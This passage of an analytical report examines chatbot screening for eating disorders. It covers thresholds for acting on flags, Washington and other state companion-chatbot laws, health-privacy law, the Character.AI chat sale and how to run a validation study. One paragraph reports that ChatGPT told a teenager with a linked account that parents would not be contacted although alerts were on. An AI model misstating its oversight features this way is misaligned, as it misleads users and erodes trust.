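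The trial is good evidence that screening by asking a question can do no measurable harm, which supports having a chatbot ask a worried user how they are. It is much weaker evidence for alerts, because it didn't test what happens when a parent hears that their child may be ill.

Learning of a diagnosis can change how people behave, even when they had felt well. *Increased Absenteeism from Work after Detection and Labeling of Hypertensive Patients* (Haynes, Sackett and colleagues, 1978) followed workers who learned through screening that they had high blood pressure. Their absence from work rose by 80%, compared with 9% among employees generally. These workers did have high blood pressure, so the study isn't about false positives, and people may react differently to a psychiatric label.

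The claim that alerts cause family conflict and concealment rests mainly on argument. A teenager who gets into trouble over a private conversation has a reason to stop mentioning food, unlink the account or open another one. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT told one teenager with a linked account that it wouldn't contact parents, although alerts were switched on. If that teenager later learned that parents could be alerted, they would have good reason not to trust ChatGPT again.

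Teenagers could also easily avoid detection by registering as adults. The institute's testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, some of which said the user was 13. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teenage version. If a false alert drives a healthy teenager to an adult account, OpenAI may miss a real illness later.

### When a flag justifies an action

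Companies need a way to weigh help for ill people against harm to well people. Write q for the probability that a flag is correct. Let B be the net benefit of acting when the person is ill and C the net harm of acting when the person is well, both compared with doing nothing. Acting on a flag then has an average benefit of q × B and an average cost of (1 − q) × C. It does more good than harm when

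q × B > (1 − q) × C

Collecting the terms in q gives q × (B + C) > C, and therefore

**q > C / (B + C)**

Only the ratio of B to C matters, so the units can be arbitrary. If B is 20 for every action, some illustrative values of C give these minimum probabilities:

| Action | C | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 1 | 4.8% |
| Withheld information | 5 | 20% |
| Alert to a parent | 20 | 50% |
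| Call to emergency services | 100 | 83% |

At a base rate of 1%, the hypothetical detector used earlier is correct for 15.4% of the people it flags, which is enough to justify showing them a banner. Among a million users, the banner would provide 180,000 units of benefit to the 9,000 ill people flagged and do 49,500 units of harm to the 49,500 well people flagged. Alerting parents instead would provide the same benefit but do 990,000 units of harm.

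In the review example, alerts are justified if the reviewers approve 15% of false flags, since 71% of alerts are then correct, but not if they approve half of them, since the share of correct alerts falls to 42%.

A detector's flags can be precise enough on average even when some of them aren't worth acting on. In the earlier table of thresholds, lowering specificity from 99% to 95% finds 1,740 more ill people but adds 39,600 false flags. Only 4.2% of the extra flags are correct, just below the 4.8% needed to justify a banner, even though 15.4% of all flags at 95% specificity are correct. On these numbers, the company should keep specificity at 99% even for a banner and set it higher for parental alerts. At 99.9% specificity, 81% of flags are correct, but the detector misses more than half of the people who are ill.

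A company can therefore set several thresholds on one score. It could show a banner at a low score and have someone review the conversation only at a high one. It shouldn't choose a threshold for the banner and later use the same flags to trigger alerts.

### Nobody has measured B or C

Nobody has measured the benefit or the harm of any of these actions for chatbot users with eating disorders. The minimum probability for a parental alert changes enormously with the values chosen:

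| | C = 5 | C = 20 | C = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 5 | 50% | 80% | 92% |
| B = 20 | 20% | 50% | 75% |
| B = 100 | 5% | 17% | 38% |

A company that wants to send alerts and a critic who opposes them can each get the result they want by choosing numbers near the bottom left or the top right, respectively. Using the formula at least requires them to state their assumptions. If OpenAI alerts parents when 20% of flags are correct, it assumes that helping one ill teenager outweighs the harm to four healthy ones.

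Using the same B for every action is also unrealistic. Showing a banner probably helps an ill person less than alerting a parent who can make a doctor's appointment. If the banner's benefit is 5 and its harm is still 1, the probability that the person is ill must be at least 17% to justify showing it, and the hypothetical detector no longer reaches that minimum. If a banner is available, an alert has to be better than both the banner and doing nothing, which raises the alert's minimum probability from 50% to 56% when its B and C are both 20.

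Averages are also misleading for some families. B may be close to zero if a teenager's parents already know about the illness. It may be negative if a parent is violent, and then no level of accuracy justifies an alert.

Follow-up interviews with families who received alerts would give a first estimate of both numbers. OpenAI could ask whether the concern was real, whether the teenager got care and whether the parent and teenager were still talking about it a month later. Even a rough estimate would be better than a guess, though families who reply may differ from those who don't.

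### The case for acting early

OpenAI argues that it is "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. The argument is stronger for eating disorders than for many other conditions, because anorexia has a high death rate, many people hide their symptoms, and parents are often central to treating teenagers. The institute also wants faster alerts, and reports that with some mental health apps for teenagers, a parent got a phone call within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure.

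The risk of death can make B very large, but only if alerts prevent deaths. Suppose a death is 10,000 times as bad as a mistaken alert. If one in 1,000 alerts about ill teenagers prevents a death, that alone makes B ten times C, and the minimum probability falls to 9%. If one in 10,000 does, B equals C and the minimum is 50% again. Other benefits, such as a shorter illness, would lower both minimums. Setting the minimum therefore requires estimating both how serious anorexia is and how often alerts change its outcome.

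OpenAI could also make it easier to justify acting early by reducing the harm from mistakes. It could warn the teenager before contacting a parent, as it warns adults who use Trusted Contact, and include the same admission that its systems may be wrong. Adding the time of the conversation would help the family work out what prompted the alert. If changes like these cut C from 20 to 10, the minimum probability would fall from 50% to 33%.

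How long a company can wait for better evidence depends on what the user has written. If the only sign is a few anxious remarks about food, there is little risk in asking a question and waiting for the answer. One of the institute's invented teenagers reported fainting and heart palpitations after practice. A real teenager with those symptoms needs prompt medical attention whatever the cause, so telling a parent would probably help even if the teenager did not have an eating disorder.

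## Washington State's duty to detect and its limits on health data

OpenAI chose to look for signs of eating disorders in teenagers' chats. From 1 January 2027, Washington State's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) will require many chatbot companies to look for them in the chats of users of any age. The state's older My Health My Data Act limits what companies may infer about a person's health, and a company that looks for eating disorders in Washington will have to comply with both laws.

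### What House Bill 2225 requires

Governor Bob Ferguson signed the bill on 24 March 2026, according to the law firm Hunton (2026). It covers "companion" chatbots, meaning systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It exempts business tools, video game characters, voice assistants on smart speakers and narrow classroom tools, mostly only if they don't also act as companions.

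The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how its maker markets it. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) notes that it may therefore cover multipurpose assistants. ChatGPT would plausibly count because it can draw on earlier conversations, although no court has ruled on the question. If general-purpose chatbots do count, their operators will be screening something close to the general population, where the base rate of eating disorder risk is low.

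An operator may not offer a companion chatbot in Washington without a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The protocol must include "reasonable methods" of recognising when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, "including eating disorders". It must also refer users to crisis resources, such as a suicide hotline or text line, and include reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from encouraging or describing self-harm. The operator must publish the protocol's details and the number of crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year.

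A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act, so the attorney general and private individuals can sue. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) lists the possible remedies as actual damages, which a court may triple, plus court orders and legal fees. California and Oregon let people claim $1,000 per violation when their actual loss is smaller, but Washington sets no minimum.

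### Eating disorders and the definition of self-harm

The Washington State Legislature defined self-harm as "intentional self-injury, with or without the intent to cause death". Most eating disorders don't fit that definition. Someone with anorexia usually restricts food out of fear of gaining weight, and someone with binge-eating disorder feels unable to stop eating. Some people with eating disorders do go without food to punish themselves.

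The law may require operators to look only for users who describe deliberately hurting themselves through eating or not eating, or it may cover any expression of an eating disorder. The broader reading seems more likely, because the law already covers deliberate self-injury and the words "including eating disorders" would otherwise add nothing. The definitions also apply "unless the context clearly requires otherwise", so a court could depart from them.

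The two readings imply different base rates. Suppose that, of a million users, 2,000 write about their eating disorder in a given year and 200 of those describe it as deliberate self-injury. With a detector that has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, about 3.5% of flags would be correct on the broad reading and 0.4% on the narrow one. But a detector built for the narrow reading could probably be much more specific, because it would look for explicit statements. A reviewer could also check each of its flags against the text, whereas the broad reading includes hints of illness that a reviewer can't confirm without talking to the user.

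Washington's detection rule mentions eating disorders, but its rule against content that encourages or describes self-harm does not. If self-harm means only intentional injury, the law might require an operator to detect a user's anorexia but still allow the chatbot to give that user a restrictive diet plan.

Gluck expects operators to have trouble distinguishing harmful language from benign talk about health. Washington's law requires only "reasonable" methods, while Oregon's requires "evidence-based" ones for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm. An evidence-based standard would be hard to meet for eating disorders. The eRisk anorexia tasks, for example, tested systems against public statements of a diagnosis, not clinical assessments of chatbot users.

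### What a referral count leaves out

Suppose three operators each have a million users, send one referral to each flagged user and publish the same total.

| | Ill and referred | Well and referred | Ill and missed | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Operator B | 500 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Operator C | 500 | 9,500 | 100 | 10,000 |

Nobody could tell Operators A, B and C apart from the figure that the law makes them publish. Operator A finds 90% of its ill users and is nearly always right when it refers someone. Operator B misses 95% of its ill users. Operator C makes as many correct and false referrals as B but misses few people, because only 600 of its users are ill.

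The real counts will be harder still to interpret. The law requires a single total, so referrals for suicidal thoughts and for eating disorders may be combined. The total counts notifications rather than people, so 10,000 notifications could mean 10,000 users or 500 users who each got 20. Operators don't have to publish their number of users. If the total doubled in a year, the cause might be more users, more distress or a lower threshold.

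Regulators could learn more from a very low count of referrals. If 2,000 users had written about an eating disorder and the operator had sent only 50 referrals, it would have reached at most 2.5% of those users, and fewer if some referrals were mistaken. But regulators would need an independent estimate of how many users had written about an eating disorder, which would require someone to read a sample of conversations.

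### Whether liability favours over-flagging

The law penalises operators for failing to maintain a detection protocol but sets no limit on false referrals. A user who is wrongly given a helpline number loses little and is unlikely to sue, while the family of someone who became dangerously ill has an obvious grievance. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a low threshold for referral.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator expects each missed case to cost it an average of $1,000 in legal risk and each false referral to cost it $1 in annoyed users. By the same reasoning as for alerts, a referral saves money on average whenever the chance of illness exceeds 1 in 1,001, or just under 0.1%. At a base rate of 1%, even people the hypothetical detector doesn't flag have a 0.106% chance of being ill, so the operator would save money by sending a referral to everyone.

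Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* warns that undefined terms, when enforced through consumer law, encourage restrictions that also affect harmless conversations. The think tank was criticising the bill's rules on emotional engagement, but the bill doesn't define "eating disorders" either.

Some features of the law weaken the incentive. The law requires reasonable methods, so missing one user isn't automatically a violation. Private claims under the Consumer Protection Act also require an injury to "business or property", which Washington's courts have held to exclude personal injury. A family could therefore find it hard to recover damages under that act for a missed illness, although the attorney general could still sue the operator.

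On balance, liability probably encourages operators to over-flag, but the harm should be small as long as a flag leads only to a referral. The harm would be much larger if operators used the same low threshold for messages to parents, which the law doesn't require.

### Georgia, California and the other states

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve laws require protocols for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (MultiState, 2026), a mid-year survey, lists only Georgia and Washington as including eating disorders.

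The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* (2026) takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires reasonable methods for identifying "eating-disorder related self-harm", which sounds narrower than Washington's wording. Someone who tells a chatbot about years of bulimia might not be covered unless they also describe hurting themselves. But Georgia doesn't define self-harm, so a court could decide that bulimia is a form of it.

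The rule against harmful content in Georgia's law covers only "severe harm", and the law's definition of that term does not include eating disorders. The law does require operators to have escalation procedures for repeated or severe signs of crisis. Its definition of a companion chatbot is also narrower. The system must be designed to simulate a relationship and ask unprompted emotional questions, so fewer general-purpose chatbots would qualify.

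Georgia's penalties could be heavier than Washington's. Its attorney general can seek up to $10,000 for each knowing violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for each affected user. An operator that knowingly left 100 users without the required protocol for 30 days could face a penalty of up to $30 million. Like Washington, Georgia requires a yearly count of referrals, which will have the same gaps.

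California's first companion chatbot law and Oregon's law cover only suicide and self-harm. Rhode Island's also covers threats to other people. According to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026), developers in the state must report the number of protocol activations to the attorney general each year.

California has since taken a different approach to eating disorders. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a second statute, signed in September, most of which applies from July 2027. It requires operators that admit children to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging disordered eating or trying to diagnose a child (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The crisis duties, which may include notifying a parent, still cover only suicide and self-harm.

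An operator can follow the rule on disordered eating without guessing which children are ill, just as Claude can pass Anthropic's tests of risky requests without identifying anyone. However, a chatbot that gives every child careful answers won't direct an ill child to treatment. Washington's law is meant to do that, but it involves many more judgements about people's health.

### When a guess becomes health data

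US federal medical privacy law mostly covers health care providers and insurers and leaves out many apps and websites. The Washington State Legislature passed the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) to close that gap. It protects information that is linked to a person and identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health. That includes information a company derives from non-health data "by any means, including algorithms or machine learning".

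The act also defines "collect" to include "infer" and "derive". An operator that infers an eating disorder from someone's recipe requests has therefore collected health data, even if the person never mentioned illness and the operator deletes the result immediately. A false positive probably counts too, even though it doesn't identify the user's real condition, because the act also covers information that a company processes to "associate" someone with a condition.

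A company may collect such data only with the person's consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide a product or service they asked for. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Sharing the data requires separate consent, except as far as sharing is necessary to provide such a product or service. People can find out what a company holds about them and have it deleted. The act gives no right to correct a record, so someone with a false flag would have to ask for its deletion, and could do so only if they knew or suspected it existed.

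House Bill 2225 requires operators to have a detection protocol before they offer a chatbot, but the older My Health My Data Act prohibits them from inferring that a user is ill unless the user consents or the inference is necessary. The older act's many exemptions include one for preventing fraud and other illegal activity, but none for complying with another state law.

Consent is an awkward way to reconcile the duty to detect with the limits on health data. If a user refuses, the operator must either stop serving them or serve them without detection, and House Bill 2225 doesn't clearly allow the latter. Turning away users who refuse would cast doubt on whether the others consented freely.

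Necessity is a better fit because the user has asked for a chatbot, and the operator can't lawfully provide one in Washington without a way of detecting risk. A court would probably accept the inferences that House Bill 2225 requires, despite the objection that the user asked for conversation, not a health screen, because courts generally try to read two laws so that both have effect.

That argument covers very little beyond detection. The newer law requires an operator to recognise a risk, show a referral and update a count, but not to label the user's account, use a human reviewer or alert a parent. An operator that does any of these would need consent or a reason why its service depends on them. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature is easier to defend in this respect because the user chooses the contact.

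### European law and Facebook's exception

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter. It bans companies from processing health data unless a specific exception applies, and it has no exception for data needed to provide a requested service. Companies can process health data with a person's explicit consent. They can also process it to protect a person's vital interests, but only when that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, which isn't true of most chatbot users. A national law could also allow detection for reasons of substantial public interest if it included suitable safeguards.

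The ban can also cover inferences. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data can be sensitive if someone could deduce a sensitive fact from it. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court held that the protection applies even if the information revealed is wrong. A mistaken guess that someone has anorexia would therefore get the same protection as a correct one.

Facebook faced this problem with suicide detection. In November 2017 it announced that software would look for signs of suicidal thoughts in posts and live videos, and that staff would review the results and sometimes contact emergency services. It planned to extend the system everywhere except the EU. The announcement didn't explain why, but observers generally attributed the exception to data protection law. In 2020 Facebook's parent company began using similar software in the EU to make posts about self-harm less visible,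 but without having staff assess whether the author needed help.

Because of the exception, Europeans weren't subject to a health inference or a review by strangers, but some of them also lost a chance of rescue. Facebook didn't publish the error rates needed to compare this benefit with this harm.

### The privacy cost of each step

The table shows how the number of people affected by detection differs at each step, using the hypothetical detector on a million users with a base rate of 1%.

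| Step | Ill people affected | Well people affected | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan every message | 10,000 | 990,000 | Software examines their words for signs of illness |
| Infer a possible eating disorder | 9,000 | 49,500 | The company has a belief about their health that they didn't give it |
| Store the flag | 9,000 | 49,500 | A breach or court order could expose it |
| Let staff read the chats | 9,000 | 49,500 | A stranger sees what they wrote |
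| Reuse or disclose the flag | Up to 9,000 | Up to 49,500 | Advertisers, insurers or a new owner could learn of it |

Scanning may do each person little harm, because a chatbot already has to process every message to answer it. It would do more harm if people who know about the scanning stopped writing about food, including some who are ill and have told nobody else.

The longer an operator stores flags, the more people a breach would expose. For an operator that flags 5,000 new people a month, a breach would expose about 5,000 people if flags are deleted after a month and about 60,000 if they are kept for a year.

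Human review can catch false flags only if staff read the flagged users' chats. In this example, five or six of every seven of those users would be well. Under the My Health My Data Act, only employees who need health data for a purpose the user agreed to, or to provide a service the user requested, may access it.

Correct flags also reduce privacy. If a chatbot flags someone who has hidden bulimia from their family and employer, a technology company then holds a record of it, and if the record leaks, the person can't truthfully deny it. A false flag creates an inaccurate health record, which may mislead anyone who sees it.

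The formula for deciding when to act on a flag can include this cost. As before, q is the chance that the flag is correct, B the benefit of acting when the person is ill and C the harm when the person is well. Let P be the privacy cost of a flag, which is the same whether the person is ill or well. Acting does more good than harm when

q × B > (1 − q) × C + P

which rearranges to

**q > (C + P) / (B + C)**

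For a helpline banner with B at 20 and C at 1, the minimum probability was 4.8%. It rises to 9.5% if the privacy harm, P, is 1 and to 19% if P is 3. The hypothetical detector is correct for only 15.4% of the people it flags, so a P of 3 would rule out even a banner.

The total also has to include the harm from scanning itself. With P at 1, the banner does 180,000 units of good, 49,500 units of harm to well people and 58,500 units of harm to privacy, which leaves 72,000 units for a million users. The system is worthwhile only if being scanned harms the average user by less than 0.072 units, or about 1/280 of the benefit of helping one ill person.

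### How chats and risk scores can change hands

Chats that users share with one company may end up with another. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company facing lawsuits over children's suicides and self-harm, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. It stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

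Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the planned sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. The sale included chats about eating disorders and self-harm with "therapist" and "physician" characters, as well as users' profiles, IP addresses, and the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to flagged users.

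Those scores may have been unrelated to eating disorders, but a company could sell eating disorder flags the same way. If the hypothetical detector had examined 21 million accounts at a base rate of 1%, the buyer would have bought 189,000 correct flags and about 1.04 million wrong ones.

*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the November sale agreement depended on a court order letting the chats move without users' further consent. Character.AI argued that its privacy policy allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). A Justice Department official and dozens of states asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but didn't require it.

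Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C., objected that the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) includes Washington State and Georgia among those states.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed in November, won the auction for the platform. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration and says the platform will keep operating. The sale still needs court approval, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that states were still opposing it before a December hearing.

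Washington's health data act normally requires a person's signed authorisation before their health data can be sold, but it doesn't treat a transfer in bankruptcy, like this one, as a sale if the transfer meets the act's other requirements. If the attorneys general are right that the buyer could ignore deletion requests, the exception shouldn't apply to Washington residents' health data. The bankruptcy court's order might still make the state's rules harder to enforce.

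### Keeping less data

The simplest way to keep a buyer from acquiring a flag is not to store it. The operator can use the detector's result within the conversation to show a referral, then discard it. It can still add one to an anonymous total, which is all that Washington's published count needs. But the detector then has no memory, and in the earlier example a detector without memory found only about half as many ill people as one with it. The operator also couldn't check later whether its flags were right.

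An operator that deleted flags after a short period, such as 30 days, would have time to review a sample of recent conversations. But it would miss illnesses that show only over several months, and it could not find out later whether a flagged person had received a diagnosis. Deleting flags also achieves little if the operator keeps the chats, since a new owner could run a detector on them again.

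Running the detector on the user's own phone would keep the flag from the operator, though the chat would usually still go to the operator's servers. A phone can run only a fairly small model, which might be less accurate. If specificity fell from 95% to 93%, the detector would flag 19,800 more well people in a million. The operator also couldn't audit the detector unless some users agreed to send back their results.

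An operator could also give users more control by asking permission before scanning, showing them any flag on their account and letting them delete it. A flagged user could then point out that they have diabetes, but someone hiding an illness could delete a correct flag just as easily. Ill users may also be more likely to refuse permission. If 70% of well users but only 40% of ill users agreed to scanning, the hypothetical detector would find 3,600 of the 10,000 ill people instead of 9,000, and only 9.4% of its flags would be correct instead of 15.4%.

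An operator could delete ordinary users' flags quickly and keep fuller records only for volunteers who agree to an audit. Washington's act could allow this because it exempts data used in public-interest research that an independent ethics board approves and monitors. The volunteers would probably be more open about their eating than other users, so the audit might overestimate how many ill people the detector finds.

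## A validation study for a detector that will act

An operator can comply with Washington's law without knowing how many ill users its detector misses. To find out, it needs a validation study, which compares the detector's flags with a more reliable judgement of who is ill. If the operator plans to act on the flags, it should also test whether acting on them helps.

Medical researchers have agreed on standards for reporting such studies. The main one for accuracy is STARD-AI, a 40-item checklist. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, report that more than 240 people helped to develop it and that 18 of its items are new or changed since the 2015 checklist for diagnostic tests in general. A second standard, DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers an AI system's first small-scale use with real patients (EQUATOR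 Network, *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*).

Neither standard sets a minimum accuracy, so researchers can follow every item and still describe a poor detector. But a checklist makes omissions easy to see. In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the researchers left blank the entries for sample size, fairness analysis and harm caused by the testing.

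### A study of real conversations

*Beyond Simulations*, from January 2026, is a useful model for a validation study. It concerns Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which ran the study with researchers from two universities. Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. The chatbot can give users a crisis number, and a separate classifier scans their messages and can display a banner.

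The researchers drew 20,000 conversations at random from users who had agreed to share data for research. An AI judge read each one four times. Psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the banner classifier had not, and confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In 77 of those cases, the chatbot had given crisis resources anyway.

That review couldn't reveal cases that the judge had missed, so clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what either system had decided. They found six cases. The judge had flagged all six, plus five conversations that weren't cases. Its sensitivity was 100%, its specificity was 99.2%, and 55% of its flags were correct. With only six cases, the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%.

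However, the judge is a research tool, and the paper gives no sensitivity for the classifier that triggers the banner. Six cases in 600 conversations imply about 200 in the full 20,000. The classifier missed at least 80, so it caught at most about 60%. If there were about 430 cases, the top of the confidence interval, that limit would rise to about 81%. The main review left out the 456 conversations that both systems flagged, and the paper doesn't report what share of banners were justified.

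The researchers say their method would need new prompts and separate clinical checks before anyone used it for disordered eating. Verily's filter covers eating disorders, but *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* tested this category only on messages written by language models. The filter missed 15 of 125 messages about eating disorder behaviour, a sensitivity of 88%. On an outside dataset of mental health messages, its specificity for crises in general fell from 99.2% to 85.9%. At a base rate of 1%, that drop would reduce the share of flags that are correct from 56% to 7%.

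Written case descriptions resemble ordinary chats even less. According to *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, most demonstrations of mental health detection by language models have used such descriptions in controlled settings.

### The target, the action and the unit

STARD-AI asks researchers to state a test's intended use, which for a chatbot detector includes what will happen after a flag. Suppose the operator wants to find adults who currently have an eating disorder, diagnosed or not. When the detector flags someone, the chatbot will explain the concern and offer a short questionnaire and information about getting assessed. The operator applies the rule for deciding when to act on a flag and concludes that at least 10% of flags must be correct. If the operator later wants to alert relatives, it will need a higher minimum and another study.

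The labels have to match this target. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a study of safety checks for mental health chatbots, clinicians labelled which concerns were relevant to judging a chatbot's reply. The researchers wanted to know whether their automated checks had fired when they should, but the labels didn't record when a check should fire. The researchers could therefore report how often the checks and the labels agreed, but not how accurate the checks were.

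The unit of analysis is harder to choose because the offer of help goes to a person, but a clinician reading transcripts can judge only what a conversation contains. The operator should therefore measure accuracy per conversation and per person, and report the two separately.

Reviewers and the detector should also get the same amount of context. One Ash user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm. The banner classifier missed later messages that used only the code, while the chatbot interpreted them correctly. A reviewer who read only those later messages would probably have missed the meaning too, and would have counted the classifier's lack of a flag as correct.

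### Transcript labels and interviews

In the cheaper reference standard, two clinicians read each transcript independently and a third settles disagreements. The clinicians shouldn't know which conversations the detector flagged, because that could influence how they interpret an ambiguous remark. The operator can mix flagged and unflagged conversations before sending them out.

Researchers usually report how often the clinicians agreed, but that figure is misleading when the condition is rare. Suppose two clinicians each read the same 1,000 conversations and each mark 20 as showing signs of an eating disorder, with only 10 in common. They agree on 980 conversations, or 98%, but they both marked only 10 of the 30 conversations that at least one of them marked.

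Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Here chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98², or 96.1%, so kappa is only 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

A high kappa can also mean that the material was easy to label. The two clinicians who labelled Verily's messages, both co-authors of the paper, had a kappa of 0.99, but the danger was explicit in 91% of the crisis messages. In the main Ash review, clinicians agreed on 332 of 343 real conversations, which implies a kappa of about 0.9. That is more impressive, although clinicians may find it harder to agree on signs of an eating disorder than on talk of suicide.

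Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the clinicians were right about the person, since someone with bulimia may use a chatbot only for unrelated tasks, such as help with spreadsheets.

A structured interview is a better way to establish who is ill. A trained interviewer asks every participant the same core questions about the diagnostic criteria and follows up unclear answers. The interviewer shouldn't know whether the detector flagged the participant, and the interview should take place soon after the conversations, since symptoms change. People can still hide symptoms, and a larger problem is that those who are most ashamed or frightened may refuse to take part.

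The operator should therefore use transcript labels for a large sample and interviews for a smaller one. The interviews would show how far the transcript labels can be trusted.

### Sampling the unflagged conversations

Suppose the detector examines a million conversations and flags 10,000. Clinicians can't read them all, so the operator draws one random sample from the flagged conversations and another from the rest. For now, a true case is a conversation in which clinicians find signs of a current eating disorder in the user.

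| | Conversations | Sampled | True cases in sample | Estimated true cases in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 990 |

Each sampled flag represents 20 flagged conversations, and each sampled unflagged conversation represents 198 unflagged ones. The detector therefore found about 2,000 of 2,990 true cases, a sensitivity of 67%. A fifth of its flags were correct, and its specificity was 99.2%.

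The estimate of 990 missed cases depends on five conversations. Five cases in 5,000 are consistent with a true rate between about 0.03% and 0.23%, which would mean between 320 and 2,310 missed cases. Sensitivity could therefore be from 46% to 86%, even if the 2,000 correct flags were known exactly. If the reviewers had found one more case, the sensitivity estimate would have fallen from 67% to 63%.

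An operator that checked only the flagged conversations would learn that 20% of flags were correct. It could not estimate the detector's sensitivity, because the 2,000 correct flags could be almost all of the true cases or a tenth of them.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tested detectors of risky chatbot replies on outside data that had no suitable labels. Where they could, the researchers checked flagged replies by hand to estimate precision. On one set of conversations involving delusions, the four detectors flagged between 15% and 38% of replies. Precision alone can't show whether the detector that flagged the fewest replies was avoiding false alarms or missing risky replies.

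Pooling the flagged and unflagged samples without weighting them would overstate the detector's sensitivity and understate its specificity. The reviewers found 105 true cases, 100 of which the detector had flagged, so the pooled sensitivity would be 95%. The pooled specificity would be 93%. This is verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects who gets checked against the reference standard. It is common in medical screening because, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, the definitive test is often too invasive or expensive to give to everyone.

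Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a similar example from cancer screening. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of those 100 and 40 of the 400 with normal scans. The scan's sensitivity is 91% among the patients who had a biopsy, but weighting the results reduces it to 57%.

They also show that weighting can't make up for having very few missed cases. In their example, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They recalculated a published cervical screening study that had reported 100% sensitivity after correction. A single missed case would have reduced that figure to 70%.

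The most reliable remedy is to read more unflagged conversations. If clinicians read 20,000 and found 20 cases, the range for sensitivity would narrow to between 57% and 77%. The operator could also draw more of its sample from conversations that scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are probably more common. The benefit is limited because, if 950,000 conversations had very low scores and clinicians read 2,500 of them, each missed case they found would represent 380.

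The operator should publish all the counts, not just summary percentages. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) reports a test of a crisis detector on 40 Reddit posts, ten of them harmless. According to the paper's figures, the detector cleared all ten harmless posts, but only 77% of the posts it cleared were harmless. It must therefore have cleared 13 posts, including three that described a crisis. Yet the paper describes a slight tendency to flag harmless posts.

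### From visible signs to illness

Interviews could change the result a great deal. Suppose that each of the million conversations came from a different user and that the operator interviewed a random sample from each of four groups:

| Group | Users | Share ill, by interview | Ill users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, clinicians saw signs | 2,000 | 70% | 1,400 |
| Flagged, clinicians saw no signs | 8,000 | 10% | 800 |
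| Not flagged, clinicians saw signs | 990 | 70% | 693 |
| Not flagged, clinicians saw no signs | 989,010 | 0.7% | 6,923 |

The share of flags that are correct is 22%, close to the 20% based on transcripts. But sensitivity drops from 67% to 22%, because most users with an eating disorder wrote nothing that a clinician would notice. The detector finds two-thirds of conversations with visible signs, but an operator that claimed it finds two-thirds of users with an eating disorder would be overstating the result threefold.

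*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference standard for positive results than for negative ones overstates both sensitivity and specificity. A validation study would do this if it interviewed only flagged users and relied on transcripts for everyone else. In this example, it would count 2,200 ill users as found and 990 as missed, for a sensitivity of 69%. The paper also describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or near-normal results had the definitive test. The researchers used a different standard for the other 74.

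Most of the expense would come from the last group in the table. With 3,000 interviews, the operator might find 21 ill people, and sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 16% to 31%. Screening with a questionnaire first could reduce the number of interviews, but the operator would still have to interview some people who screened negative. In the English psychiatric survey, interviewers found 13 cases among people who had screened negative.

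### Cost, consent and the reviewers

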